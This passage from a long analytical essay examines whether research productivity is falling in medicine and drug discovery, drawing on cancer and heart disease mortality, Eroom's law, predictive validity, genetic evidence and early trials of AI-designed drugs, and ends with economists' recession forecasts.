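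Waterworks do seem to have reduced typhoid, but the claim that they explain half of the decline in mortality is doubtful. The smaller estimate doesn't revive McKeown's nutrition theory, because it leaves out what families did for themselves once they believed in germs, such as boiling milk and washing their hands. Those habits left few dated records that economists could use. Lichtenberg (2018), in *The Long-run Impact of New Medical Ideas on Cancer Survival and Mortality*, quotes a 2006 survey by Cutler, Deaton and Lleras-Muney, which "tentatively" names the application of scientific advance as the ultimate determinant of health. That tentative conclusion seems about right, since knowledge probably accounts for a large part of the fall in infectious disease, but nobody has a trustworthy percentage.

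The discovery took much longer to apply than to make. No large American city chlorinated its water supply until 1908, more than half a century after Snow's comparison. A hundred more researchers like Snow in 1855 would not have shortened the delay much, because cities had to raise money and lay pipes.

### Counting years of life saved

For cancer and heart disease there are much better records of research, and Bloom and colleagues use them to calculate research productivity disease by disease. Since life expectancy rises by roughly equal steps, they measure progress as the years of life that a fall in deaths from one disease saves:

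years of life saved per person = share of deaths due to the disease × years lost per death × percentage fall in its death rate

The formula comes from a simple model in which people face a constant yearly risk δ₁ of dying from cancer and δ₂ of dying from anything else. Life expectancy is then 1/(δ₁ + δ₂), and a small fall in δ₁ raises it by the product of the three terms above. The first term is δ₁/(δ₁ + δ₂) and the second is life expectancy itself. When risks vary with age, the same three terms apply, apart from a correction that is usually small.

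For example, if cancer causes 20% of deaths, each of these deaths shortens a life by 12 years, and the cancer death rate falls by 10%, the average person gains 0.2 × 12 × 0.1 = 0.24 years, or 240 years per 1,000 people. If the death rate then stays at its new level, the count for the next period is zero, because the formula measures the pace of improvement rather than the quality of treatment.

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort on a disease by counting the papers that librarians at PubMed, the main database of biomedical publications, have labelled as being about it. A narrower count includes only those also labelled as clinical trials. Papers serve here as a measure of research input rather than output, because spending is hard to split up by disease. This is reasonable if each paper takes about as much work as it used to. Clancy's finding that papers per author changed little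 over the 20th century gives that assumption some support.

The results are in the table. The column for the pace of improvement is the rise in effort divided by the fall in productivity.

| Disease and period | Research counted | Rise in research effort | Yearly pace of improvement, end against start | Fall in research productivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | Papers | 3.5-fold | 2.9 times | 1.2-fold |
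| All cancers, 1975–2006 | Trials | 14.1-fold | 2.9 times | 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | Papers | 5.9-fold | 0.7 times | 8.2-fold |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | Trials | 16.3-fold | 0.7 times | 22.6-fold |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | Papers | 5.1-fold | about the same | 5.3-fold |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | Trials | 24.2-fold | about the same | 25.3-fold |

For cancer as a whole, survival was improving nearly three times as fast at the end of the period as at the start. Research productivity fell only because the number of papers grew by slightly more than the rate of improvement did. Heart disease fits the usual pattern better, since the number of papers a year grew fivefold while the yearly gain stayed roughly the same.

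For cancer, the measured fall in research productivity depends heavily on the choice of dates. Years of life saved peaked around 1990 at more than 100 per 1,000 people, then declined to about 60 in the 2000s. Research productivity rose until the mid-1980s and fell afterwards. Each cancer trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, and just over one in 2006. A series starting in 1985 would therefore show a roughly sevenfold fall per trial, rather than 4.8-fold. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some fields ideas may get easier to find at first, then harder. This is plausible, because a new tool such as combination chemotherapy can open up many treatments at once. The idea production function with a single fixed β can't produce a rise followed by a fall, so an exponent estimated from either half of the period would have given misleading predictions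 for the other.

Bowen and Casadevall (2015) make a similar comparison for American biomedical research as a whole in *Increasing disparities between resource inputs and outcomes*. They argue that over five decades, rising investment and growing knowledge have not brought comparable gains in health. According to their main figures, as reported by The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, the number of scientists in the United States had grown about ninefold since 1965, and the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, about fourfold. Over the same period, the number of new drugs approved had only doubled, and life expectancy had kept rising by about two months a year.

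Taken literally, these figures mean that each scientist now adds a ninth as much to life expectancy as in 1965. But many of those scientists don't study disease, and much medical research aims to relieve pain or restore sight rather than postpone death. Life expectancy also depends on smoking, obesity and car crashes. The comparison shows that health gains haven't grown in proportion to research, but it's too coarse to show much more.

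### Survival after diagnosis and deaths in the population

For cancer, Bloom and colleagues use the share of patients who die within five years of diagnosis, which can fall even if nobody lives longer. Their heart disease figures don't have this weakness, because there they use the death rate among everyone aged 55 to 64. They chose that measure because much of the improvement came from people who never developed the disease.

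Screening can raise five-year survival rates without helping anyone live longer. Suppose a man's prostate cancer will kill him at 70 whatever his doctors do. If he first sees a doctor about symptoms at 67, he dies within five years of diagnosis. If a blood test finds the tumour at 63, he counts as a five-year survivor, although he still dies at 70. Screening also finds slow-growing tumours that would never have killed anyone, and those patients raise the survival rate too.

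Welch, Schwartz and Woloshin (2000), in *Are Increasing 5-Year Survival Rates Evidence of Success Against Cancer?*, compared 20 types of cancer between the 1950s and the 1990s. The types with the largest gains in survival were no more likely than the others to show a fall in death rates. They did tend to be the types that doctors had begun to diagnose more often, as we would expect if better detection explained much of the gain in survival.

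This casts doubt on the hump in cancer research productivity. The measured gains in survival peaked around 1990, as mammography and the blood test for prostate cancer were spreading quickly. The age-adjusted American cancer death rate was still rising then and didn't start falling until after 1991. Death rates are also a poor guide to medical knowledge, since much of the rise was lung cancer from cigarettes smoked decades before. But measured survival improved fastest while the death rate was still rising, which needs some explanation, and earlier diagnosis is an obvious candidate.

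Lichtenberg makes the most direct attempt to connect cancer survival to new knowledge. Librarians label each PubMed paper with an average of about nine subject headings, chosen from a list of about 28,000 to which they add roughly 200 a year. Lichtenberg measures how new a paper's ideas are by the share of its headings that first appeared after 1975. The measure is noisy because some new headings describe old ideas. For example, "Alcohol Drinking in College" became a heading in 2016. But recent headings appear more than twice as often in papers that acknowledge both government and private funding as in papers that mention no funding, so the measure does seem to pick up something about research.

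He then asks whether survival later improved more for types of cancer whose literature took up more new ideas. He adjusts for the number of patients diagnosed and for how long similar people without cancer live. New ideas in papers up to nine years old had no detectable link to survival, but those in papers 12 to 24 years old were associated with clearly better survival. This fits case studies of medical research, several of which put the delay between research and practice at about 17 years.

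Between 1994 and 2008, the share of American cancer patients who lived for at least five years rose from 52.1% to 61.2%. Lichtenberg estimates that newer ideas may explain about 70% of this gain. That figure is an average of estimates for different delays, which range from 48% for a delay of 24 years to 94% for a delay of 12. It also depends on how the types of cancer are combined. Lichtenberg divides the predicted gain by the average gain within each type, but the combined survival rate rose by less, and the same predicted gain would account for all of that rise.

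Earlier diagnosis could inflate this estimate. Doctors may also have learned to detect cancers with active literatures earlier, in which case new ideas would be associated with longer survival after diagnosis even if patients didn't live longer. Accounting for the number of patients diagnosed only partly solves this problem. Leaving out prostate cancer, where screening changed the most, makes the main estimates somewhat smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

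Lichtenberg therefore also looks at deaths, since diagnosing a cancer earlier doesn't by itself change when the patient dies. He estimates that newer ideas reduced the years of life lost to cancer before age 80 by 26% between 1999 and 2013, or by 38% per person. The actual fall per person was 8%. The 38% appears to be higher because the population grew, which new ideas did not cause, so 26% looks like the better figure. For even 26% to be right, the years lost per person would have had to rise by about a quarter without new ideas. Lichtenberg suggests that people saved from heart disease were living long enough to die of cancer. This must have happened to some extent, but smoking was declining, which should have reduced cancer deaths. His evidence supports the claim that new knowledge helps cancer patients after a long delay. The size of the effect is much less certain, and 70% is probably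 nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

The table of research productivity compares each year's gains with the same year's papers, so it doesn't account for this delay. If research grows steadily, a constant delay makes little difference to the trend. At 4% growth a year, effort 17 years earlier was about half as large at both ends of the series, so the ratio between the two ends stays the same. The delay matters much more if research jumps suddenly. If AI multiplied cancer research a hundredfold next year, survival might change little for a decade unless trials and the adoption of treatments sped up as well.

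### Whether the trial counts are right

The most serious challenge to the medical results concerns how clinical trials are counted. Durvasula, Eyuboglu and Ritzwoller (2025) argue in *Counting Clinical Trials* that PubMed's "clinical trial" label is a bad guide to which papers report a trial. The label is applied to reviews and other papers that only discuss trials, and it is missing from some papers that report real ones. Papers that only discuss trials have multiplied, so the number of labelled papers can grow even if the number of trials does not.

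To get a better count, Durvasula and colleagues labelled about 3,000 papers by hand and used them to test whether GPT-4 could recognise reports of drug trials in people. GPT-4 did well, but running it on all 1.8 million candidate papers would have cost about $130,000, so the researchers had it label 64,000 and trained smaller, free language models on its answers. Combined, these models matched GPT-4's accuracy, though about 18% of the papers they picked out were not trials.

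It found 152,027 trial reports published between 2010 and 2022, with almost no change in the yearly number. The share with public funding and the pattern of citations from leading journals also changed little. Over the same period, the number of papers that cite trials without reporting one grew substantially. Durvasula and colleagues conclude, partly from the cost of each approved drug, that there isn't enough evidence to reject the hypothesis that the drug industry's productivity has been stable since 2010.

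This is convincing for the years it covers, but they come after the cancer series ends. Bloom and colleagues' data stop in 2006 for cancer and in 2011 for heart disease. Durvasula and colleagues begin in 2010 because medical journals had by then agreed on a standard format for reporting trials, and earlier papers are harder to compare. We can't infer from a flat count after 2010 how many cancer trials there were in 1975 or 2006. The count also includes only drug trials, not trials of surgery or screening, and it combines all diseases, so a rise in cancer trials could have been offset by a fall elsewhere.

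A change in labelling may also have affected the cancer series, which ends in 2006. Durvasula and colleagues report that 19,937 papers carried the general "clinical trial" label in 2005 and only 7,518 in 2006, apparently because the librarians had switched to more specific labels. If the search used by Bloom and colleagues missed the relabelled papers, their final count was too low, and they understated the fall in productivity rather than exaggerating it.

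Cancer survival was improving 2.9 times as fast in 2006 as in 1975, so productivity per trial would have stayed constant if the true number of trials had also risen 2.9-fold. The number labelled as trials rose 14.1-fold. For labelling errors to explain the difference, about four in five of the trials labelled in 2006 would have to be mistakes, and none of those labelled in 1975, which is unlikely. For heart disease, the pace of improvement didn't change, so productivity fell if the true number of trials has grown at all since 1968. It almost certainly has, because large randomised trials in cardiology were rare in the 1960s and common by the 2000s.

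Counting all papers may exaggerate the growth of research effort. Durvasula and colleagues find that summaries of existing literature make up a larger share of journal publications than they used to, and these may take less work than original research. This could change the result for cancer, where productivity per paper fell only 1.2-fold. The number of papers rose 3.5-fold between 1975 and 2006, but if true effort rose less than 2.9-fold, productivity didn't fall. The falls for breast cancer and heart disease are too large for this to reverse them.

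### Deaths in the 2020s

Bloom and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the years of life gained per decade had shown no sign of declining since 1950. Gains have been much smaller since then. The National Center for Health Statistics (2026), in *Mortality in the United States, 2024*, put American life expectancy at a record 79.0 years in 2024, compared with the previous peak of 78.9 in 2014. Life expectancy used to rise by 1.8 years per decade, but it rose by only 0.1 years between 2014 and 2024, even though cancer treatment improved a good deal.

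Most of the fall in life expectancy, and of the recovery since, had little to do with understanding of cancer or heart disease. Covid-19 and drug overdoses pulled life expectancy down to 76.4 years in 2021. It rose again as the pandemic receded and overdose deaths fell, by about a quarter in 2024 alone. If research productivity were calculated from life expectancy, it would appear to have collapsed after 2014 and then recovered sharply.

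Deaths from particular diseases are more informative. King and colleagues (2025), in *Heart Disease Mortality in the United States, 1970 to 2022*, found that the age-adjusted death rate from heart disease fell by 66% over that period, and the rate from heart attacks by almost 90%. Deaths from heart failure and abnormal heart rhythms rose, partly because people who survive a heart attack live on with damaged hearts. Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Cancer Statistics, 2026*, report that the American cancer death rate fell by about a third between 1991 and 2023. Five-year survival rose from about half in the mid-1970s to 70%, though earlier diagnosis will have contributed to this figure, as it did to the older ones.

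Goddard and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the causes in *Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts, 1975–2020*. They modelled deaths from five common cancers without progress in each of prevention, screening and treatment, and estimated that this progress had averted 5.9 million deaths in the United States. Prevention and screening accounted for about 80% of these and better treatment for the rest. More than half of the total came from people giving up smoking or never starting. For breast cancer, however, treatment accounted for about three quarters of the deaths averted. Ford and colleagues (2007), in *Explaining the Decrease in U.S. Deaths from Coronary Disease, 1980–2000*, attributed the fall in deaths from coronary heart disease almost equally to treatment and to changes in risk factors such as cholesterol, blood pressure and smoking.

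The gains from prevention also depended on understanding. People gave up cigarettes largely because a small number of epidemiologists, including Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, showed around 1950 that smoking causes lung cancer. The research was cheap, and most of the benefit came decades later, as the share of American adults who smoke fell from 42% in 1965 to about 11%. Cancer papers published in the 1990s and 2000s contributed almost nothing to this benefit. If we divide each year's gains by that year's papers, we credit recent researchers with the results of much older discoveries, and researchers will seem less productive if those results run out.

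High blood pressure shows how much can remain undone after research succeeds. Doctors have known for decades that it causes heart attacks and strokes, and effective drugs cost a few cents a day. Yet in a 2021–2023 national survey by the National Center for Health Statistics, nearly half of American adults had high blood pressure, and only about one in five of them had it under control.

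## Finding new drugs

Drug discovery offers a more direct check than death rates on what research spending buys, because regulators count the drugs they approve and companies report what they spend. *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (2012), by Jack Scannell and colleagues, measured how many new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending. This number halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a fall of 7.4% a year and roughly 100-fold in total. They called the trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

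The yearly number of new drugs held steady at between 20 and 30 until about 2010, while spending per drug kept growing, according to Scannell's essay for the OECD, *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*.

Bloom and colleagues find a slower decline. Relihan, in *New ideas are getting harder to find*, reports their estimate that drug research effort has grown by 6% a year since the 1970s while productivity has fallen by 3.5% a year, halving about every 20 years. Their series starts later than Scannell's. They also divide spending by wages, which have risen faster than prices, so they treat some of what Scannell counts as extra research as higher pay.

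### Four proposed causes

Scannell and colleagues attribute most of the decline to four causes. One is what they call the "better than the Beatles" problem. New songs would sell badly if they had to be better than the Beatles' and every Beatles record were free. Similarly, a company would struggle to sell a blood pressure drug that is only slightly better than the ones that already cost a few cents a day. Drugs without patent protection made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and make up over 90% today. Companies have therefore moved to diseases like advanced Alzheimer's, where research has had less success.

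The "cautious regulator" problem is that each drug scandal leads to stricter rules, which governments rarely relax. The main tightening in the United States came in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects. The "throw money at it" tendency is companies' habit of responding to difficulties by adding staff and raising budgets, which high profits let them afford. The "basic research–brute force" bias is the industry's tendency to overestimate how much molecular biology and mass screening improve the odds that a drug will work in people.

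In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell told Lubroth that these causes still broadly explain the decline up to 2010. He would no longer single out the regulator, because it probably reflects what society wants, and few people would now accept the way doctors experimented on patients in the 1950s. He also thinks companies have become more careful with money since their returns began to fall around 2000.

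Only the fourth cause is directly about understanding. The other three would make new drugs more expensive even if researchers understood disease better every year. The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, a biotech investor's 2026 essay, cites George Yancopoulos, co-founder of the drug company Regeneron, as saying that a trial cost $10,000 per patient when the company began in 1988 and can now cost as much as $500,000. Even after inflation, testing an idea has become far more expensive, regardless of whether the idea is good. Drugs per dollar could therefore fall 100-fold even if what researchers learn from a given amount of work fell much less, or not at all.

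### Since 2010

The decline stopped around 2010. Scannell told Lubroth that the number of drugs per billion dollars has since "bumped around flat". Recent approvals fit his description better than that of the investor's essay, which describes the fall as continuing. According to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026), its main drug centre approved 46 new drugs in 2025, close to the ten-year average of 47. Yearly totals in that decade ranged from 22 to 59.

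Spending has not changed enough to affect this conclusion either. *Global R&D Trends 2026* (IQVIA Institute, 2026) reports that funding was lower in 2025 than in 2024 but well above its pre-pandemic level. The institute, which is the research arm of a company that sells data and trial services to drug makers, counted 79 new active substances launched worldwide in 2025 and expects 70 to 80 a year over the next five years.

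The number of new drugs may stay flat even as each drug achieves less. Half of the drugs the FDA approved in 2025 are for rare diseases, which the agency defines as those affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans. As approvals rose after 2010, the number of eligible patients per drug fell. A treatment for Barth syndrome, a very rare heart and muscle disease, counts as much as a new cholesterol drug. The count can also understate progress, because a few products, such as the Covid-19 vaccines, are far more valuable than the average one.

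Durvasula and colleagues found that the number of trials stayed flat after 2010. If that count is right, companies got more drugs out of each trial, because yearly approvals rose to about twice their earlier level. *Medical Research as a Productivity Indicator*, an earlier paper on the same count by Durvasula, Eyuboglu and Ritzwoller (2024), cites work that attributes falling drug productivity to the rising price of trials rather than their number. This suggests that productivity per trial has risen since 2010 while productivity per dollar has stayed level. The comparison is rough because trials for rare diseases are often smaller.

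### Better tools, worse results

The long decline is puzzling because the tools of drug research improved enormously during it. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) lists some of the gains. New methods in the 1980s and 1990s let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster after the 1970s. The hours needed to work out a protein's structure with X-rays fell at least a thousandfold over 50 years, and the cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein fell tenfold after the mid-1990s.

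Jones's bottleneck model can explain why such gains might achieve little, but not why results got worse, because improving one task in the model never slows down the whole process. Rising trial costs explain part of the decline. But drugs that entered clinical trials also became more likely to fail than in the 1970s, even though companies were choosing from far more candidates, with far more data about each.

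Scannell and Bosley argue that the laboratory tests had become worse at predicting what happens in patients. They call a test's ability to predict this its predictive validity. A test has high predictive validity if it ranks candidate drugs in nearly the same order as a later, more reliable test would, ideally one in patients. They measure it as the correlation ρ between the two sets of results, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the test is useless.

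Errors in prediction matter so much because good candidates are rare and companies filter them through several tests in a row. Each test multiplies the ratio of good to bad candidates:

new ratio = old ratio × (share of good candidates that pass ÷ share of bad candidates that pass)

Suppose a company starts with 1,000 bad drug candidates for every good one, and uses three tests that make mistakes independently. If each test passes 80% of the good candidates and 10% of the bad ones, it improves the ratio of good to bad eightfold. Together, the three tests improve it 512-fold, leaving about two bad candidates for every good one. If each test instead passes 20% of the bad candidates, the total improvement is only 64-fold, leaving about 16 bad candidates for every good one.

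### What a better test is worth

A simple calculation shows how predictive validity compares with testing more candidates. Suppose a company tests N candidates and picks the one with the highest score. Scores and true worth both follow a normal distribution, and we measure both in standard deviations from the average. We can then write a candidate's true worth as

true worth = ρ × score + √(1 − ρ²) × luck

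where luck averages zero and is unrelated to the score. The luck term therefore drops out of the average, so

expected worth of the pick = ρ × expected highest score among N candidates

The expected highest score is 3.24 for 1,000 candidates, 3.85 for 10,000 and 4.86 for a million. Multiplying by ρ gives the worth of the pick:

| Correlation ρ | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
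| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 1.16 | 1.46 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.43 |
| 0.6 | 1.94 | 2.31 | 2.92 |
| 0.9 | 2.92 | 3.47 | 4.38 |

With ρ at 0.5, testing 10,000 candidates instead of 1,000 raises the expected worth from 1.62 to 1.93. Raising ρ to 0.6 and still testing only 1,000 gives 1.94, so increasing the correlation by 0.1 helps about as much as testing ten times as many candidates. The same increase is equivalent to even more candidates when the test is poor. Going from 0.2 to 0.3 achieves as much as testing a thousand times as many, because it raises the expected worth by half, while the highest score grows very slowly with N.

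Scannell and Bosley use a more realistic measure, the share of chosen candidates that turn out to work. They find that for much of the range they examine, an extra 0.1 in correlation matters more than a tenfold increase in the number of candidates. When the correlation is very low, testing more candidates hardly helps. Adding more tests is also a poor substitute for a higher correlation. In one of their examples, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 requires screening 14 candidates for each good one found, compared with 70 for three tests in a row with correlations of 0.6. A second test can even make decisions worse if it mostly agrees with the first and provides little information about patients. It is therefore risky to check a new laboratory model, or an AI system, only by whether it agrees with existing models.

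They argue that predictive validity fell because good models became redundant once they had led to good drugs. Animals with bacterial infections or high blood pressure responded to drugs much as people do, so researchers found excellent drugs for these conditions. Those drugs are now cheap, and companies have little reason to use the models again. The models still in use are for diseases like advanced cancers, where they predict poorly and so never lead to the drugs that would make them redundant. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*, a 2023 review, cites a finding that only about a third of highly cited animal studies carried over into randomised trials in people.

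This is a good explanation of how results could get worse while tools improved, but it's still a hypothesis. Nobody has measured the average ρ of the industry's models in 1960 and today, and companies rarely learn how the candidates they rejected would have done. Scannell and Bosley criticise the idea that researchers have already picked the "low-hanging fruit" because it may be circular, with low productivity as the only evidence that the remaining drugs are harder to find. Their own explanation may be circular in a similar way until someone measures predictive validity independently. Their calculations do show that a fall in predictive validity too small for most researchers to notice could cancel out a tenfold or even hundredfold gain in screening.

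If they are right, companies should be spending heavily on better models. Scannell argues that companies don't because, once early trials show that a new approach works, competitors can use it to develop their own drugs without having paid for the model that led to it. Academics have little incentive to do the work either, since checking whether a mouse model resembles a human disease is slow and rarely leads to a famous paper.

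### Evidence from human genes

Human genetics can help predict how a drug will affect people. Most drugs act on a particular molecule in the body, usually a protein, called the drug's target. Some people inherit a gene variant that weakens a protein, which is a little like a lifelong trial of a drug that blocks it. For example, people with inactive copies of the gene PCSK9 have low cholesterol and unusually few heart attacks, and drugs that block the PCSK9 protein also lower cholesterol.

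*Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) compared drug programmes with and without supporting genetic evidence. About 10% of programmes that enter clinical trials end in approval, but those with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without. If the success rate without support is 8.5%, the rate with support would be about 22%, and failures per approved drug would fall from about 11 to between three and four. This would save a lot of money, since failures account for most of the cost of drug development, but nearly four in five supported programmes would still fail.

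The advantage grows with confidence about which gene is responsible, but hardly depends on how strongly the gene variant affects the disease. *Leveraging large-scale multi-omics evidences to identify therapeutic targets from genome-wide association studies* (2024) finds a similar pattern. Approval was 2.84 times as likely for targets where a probably harmful variant changes the protein, but 1.57 times as likely where the evidence came from variants linked to the levels of molecules such as RNA. Both results fit the idea that the advantage comes from knowing the cause.

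The figure of 2.6 is uncertain for two reasons. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics*, a 2023 review, notes that earlier studies of this kind looked back at old programmes, most of which companies hadn't chosen for genetic reasons. It is therefore unclear how much the odds improve when a company uses genetic evidence to pick its targets. Geneticists may also study a gene more closely once a drug for it has succeeded, which would make the genetic support look more predictive than it was. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved*, tested this by checking whether genetic evidence predicted later successes. It did for diseases caused by a single gene. An improvement of two to three times seems well supported for such diseases, but less certain for common ones like depression, where many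 genes each contribute a little.

Cheap sequencing may therefore have helped drug discovery after all, once researchers used it to study patients. Scannell attributes part of the rise in approvals after 2010 to genetics, because it lets companies identify the causes of rare diseases and build laboratory models that resemble those diseases. Genetics has helped much less with common diseases.

### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

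Clinical trials run in three phases. Phase I mainly tests safety and dose in a small group, phase II tests for signs that the drug works, and phase III tests whether it works in hundreds or thousands of patients. If AI mainly produces better molecules, more drugs should pass phase I. If it also improves understanding of disease, more should pass phase II, where drugs aimed at the wrong target usually fail.

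Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies passed phase I 75% of the time in the most recent three years, a much higher rate than similar companies' programmes without AI. They did about as well as the others in phase II, and too few had got through phase III to compare. The largest group of AI-enabled programmes used AI to design a molecule, usually for a known target. The number of programmes is small, and industry-wide success rates didn't change.

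Roland argues that the phase II result is good news, because if AI were only pushing weak drugs through phase I, more of them would fail in phase II. This is correct, and it means a larger share of candidates reach approval. If phase I success rose from 50% to 75% and nothing else changed, the same number of candidates would produce 1.5 times as many approved drugs. But each approved drug would still need as many phase II and phase III trials as before, which are the most expensive trials.

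Individual trials give a similar impression, though there is room for argument about which drugs count as AI-designed:

| Drug and disease | What computers contributed | Trial | Participants | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rentosertib, lung scarring | Target and molecule | Phase IIa, published 2025 | 71 | Lung capacity rose 98 ml at the highest dose and fell 20 ml on placebo |
| Zasocitinib, psoriasis | Molecule for a known target | Phase IIb, published 2024 | 259 | Skin improved by at least 75% in about two thirds of patients at the two highest doses and 6% on placebo |
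| REC-994, malformed blood vessels in the brain | New use for an existing compound | Phase II, reported 2024 | 62 | Safe, but early signs of benefit did not last, and the company dropped it in 2025 |
| BEN-2293, eczema | Target and molecule | Phase IIa, reported 2023 | 91 | Safe, but no better than placebo against itching or inflammation |

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the most interesting of these because AI helped choose the target as well as the molecule. But each group had only about 18 patients, who took the drug for 12 weeks, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. The result justifies a larger trial but doesn't establish that the drug works. Zasocitinib has the strongest evidence. Its developer, Takeda, announced in December 2025 that the drug had also succeeded in two phase III trials. Its designers relied heavily on physics-based computer simulation to make a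 better molecule for a target that others had already shown to matter, since a drug that acts on it was on the market.

Scannell expects AI to help, but he doubts that it will transform the industry soon. He thinks much of biology is limited by data rather than algorithms, and that an AI system trained on poor disease models will only produce wrong answers faster. He is more hopeful about companies that start with human tissue or patient data and use AI to learn more from them. The investor's essay makes a stronger case for optimism. It compares AI to human genetics and to biological drugs such as antibodies, which succeed roughly twice as often as conventional small molecules. These precedents show that new methods can improve the odds of success two- or threefold. Better phase II results would be evidence that AI is doing the same, but they haven't appeared yet.

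### Which years thinking can save

The most widely used breakdown of development time comes from *How to Improve R&D Productivity* (2010), by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly. The breakdown starts once researchers have chosen a target, so it leaves out the years of basic research beforehand.

| Stage | Years | What mostly sets the pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding molecules that act on the target | 1.0 | Thinking and laboratory tests |
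| Turning them into promising leads | 1.5 | Thinking and laboratory tests |
| Refining the leads | 2.0 | Thinking and laboratory tests |
| Safety tests before human trials | 1.0 | Animals and manufacturing |
| Phase I | 1.5 | Volunteers |
| Phase II | 2.5 | Patients |
| Phase III | 2.5 | Patients |
| Approval and launch | 1.5 | Regulators |
| Total | 13.5 | |

AI can most obviously shorten the first three stages, which take 4.5 years. Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from choosing a target to a candidate ready for safety tests, which would save three years. Even if these stages took no time, development would still take nine years, so it would be only 1.5 times as fast.

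Even the gain from finding candidates sooner happens only once. Suppose a company can afford to start ten clinical programmes a year and one in ten succeeds, so it gets one new drug a year. If it finds the candidates 4.5 years sooner, its first drugs arrive earlier, but it still gets one a year unless it can pay for more trials. If its success rate rises to one in five, it gets two drugs a year for as long as the improvement lasts, even if no stage gets faster.

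Funding for trials does seem to be a constraint. The investor's essay cites a 2024 report for the American health department, which attributes only 7% of direct spending on a drug to work before human trials and about 68% to the three clinical phases. The essay also repeats a story from Ben Liu, the head of Formation Bio, about offering a promising drug to a large company and hearing that it already had more good drugs than it could afford to develop. The investor argues, however, that small biotech companies usually sell their drugs before phase III, so early work makes up about 30% of their spending and cheaper discovery would attract more investment. That could well make investors richer, but patients would get more drugs only if someone then paid for the later trials.

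Some of the remaining nine years is taken up by regulatory review and gaps between trials, rather than by waiting for biological results. The FDA is testing a scheme that aims to cut its reviews from 10–12 months to one or two, although its first decision under the scheme concerned the relaunch of an existing antibiotic. Between trials, companies analyse results, raise money and plan the next step, and the IQVIA Institute found that these gaps grew by three months in 2025. AI could plausibly help with the analysis and planning.

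Recruiting and treating patients takes longer to speed up. The IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics* (2025) calls enrolment the largest opportunity for shortening trials. AI may find suitable patients faster by searching medical records, but patients still have to agree to take part and then take the drug for long enough to test it. The FDA approved nerandomilast, a drug for the same lung disease as rentosertib, in 2025 after a phase III trial in which 1,177 patients took the drug or a placebo for at least a year.

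Better thinking could shorten such trials indirectly by producing drugs that work better. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, measured against the natural variation between patients, so doubling the effect cuts the number to about a quarter. Choosing patients whose disease has the cause that the drug treats can also reduce the number needed. Researchers could also save years by measuring something that changes early, such as a blood marker, instead of waiting for deaths or heart attacks. But to find out whether a marker is a reliable substitute, they first have to follow patients long enough to see the deaths and heart attacks it is supposed to predict.

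## Predicting and steering the economy

Drug developers can test a treatment on patients, but economists mostly have to wait for the next recession or bout of inflation to test their ideas. Their predictions are unusually well documented, because central banks, governments and private firms have published dated forecasts for decades. These forecasts have improved little relative to the effort put into them. There is a stronger case that governments now handle financial crises better than they did in 1930.

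### The growth of the profession

American universities awarded 200 doctorates in economics in 1949–50 and 1,245 in 2020–21, according to the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) table *Degrees in economics, history, political science and government, and sociology* (2022). About half of the rise came before 1970. The yearly number then barely changed for three decades, going from 794 to 851. However, a National Science Foundation table, *Economics degrees awarded, by degree level and sex of recipient*, lists 627 doctorates for 1966, over a third more than NCES.

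The stock of economists has grown faster than the yearly number of graduates. Universities awarded about 34,000 economics doctorates in the 35 years to 2021. In the 35 years to 1949, they awarded about 71,000 doctorates in all fields, according to the National Academies' *Historical Trends*. If economics had the same 3% share of those as it did in 1950, about 2,200 were in economics, and the stock has grown roughly 15-fold. This estimate is rough because it ignores everyone who left the profession or the country.

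The number of economics papers also grew. Pollock, in *Getting Better All the Time?*, counted 5,081 articles in 1970 and 6,403 in 1976, growth of about 4% a year.

Central banks changed even more. Bankers, lawyers and businessmen held most of the top posts at the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, until the early 1970s, according to Acosta and Cherrier's *The transformation of economic analysis at the Board of Governors* (2021). Academic critics in the 1960s complained that the Fed's policymakers relied on the "tone and feel" of the market. Acosta and Cherrier cite an estimate that the Fed's research departments now employ nearly half of the money and banking economists listed by the American Economic Association. The staff of the Fed's Board is about ten times as large as in 1936, according to the Mercatus Center, though many of them, including bank supervisors, do no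 research.

### Recessions

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared the average private forecast and the forecasts of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) with outcomes in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It defined a recession as a calendar year in which output fell, and found 153 of them in 1,306 country-years.

| Date of forecast | Recessions missed, private | Recessions missed, IMF | False alarms, private | False alarms, IMF |
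| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April of the year before | 148 | 147 | 8 | 14 |
| October of the year before | 139 | 136 | 18 | 11 |
| April of the recession year | 69 | 72 | 27 | 24 |
| October of the recession year | 35 | 40 | 33 | 27 |

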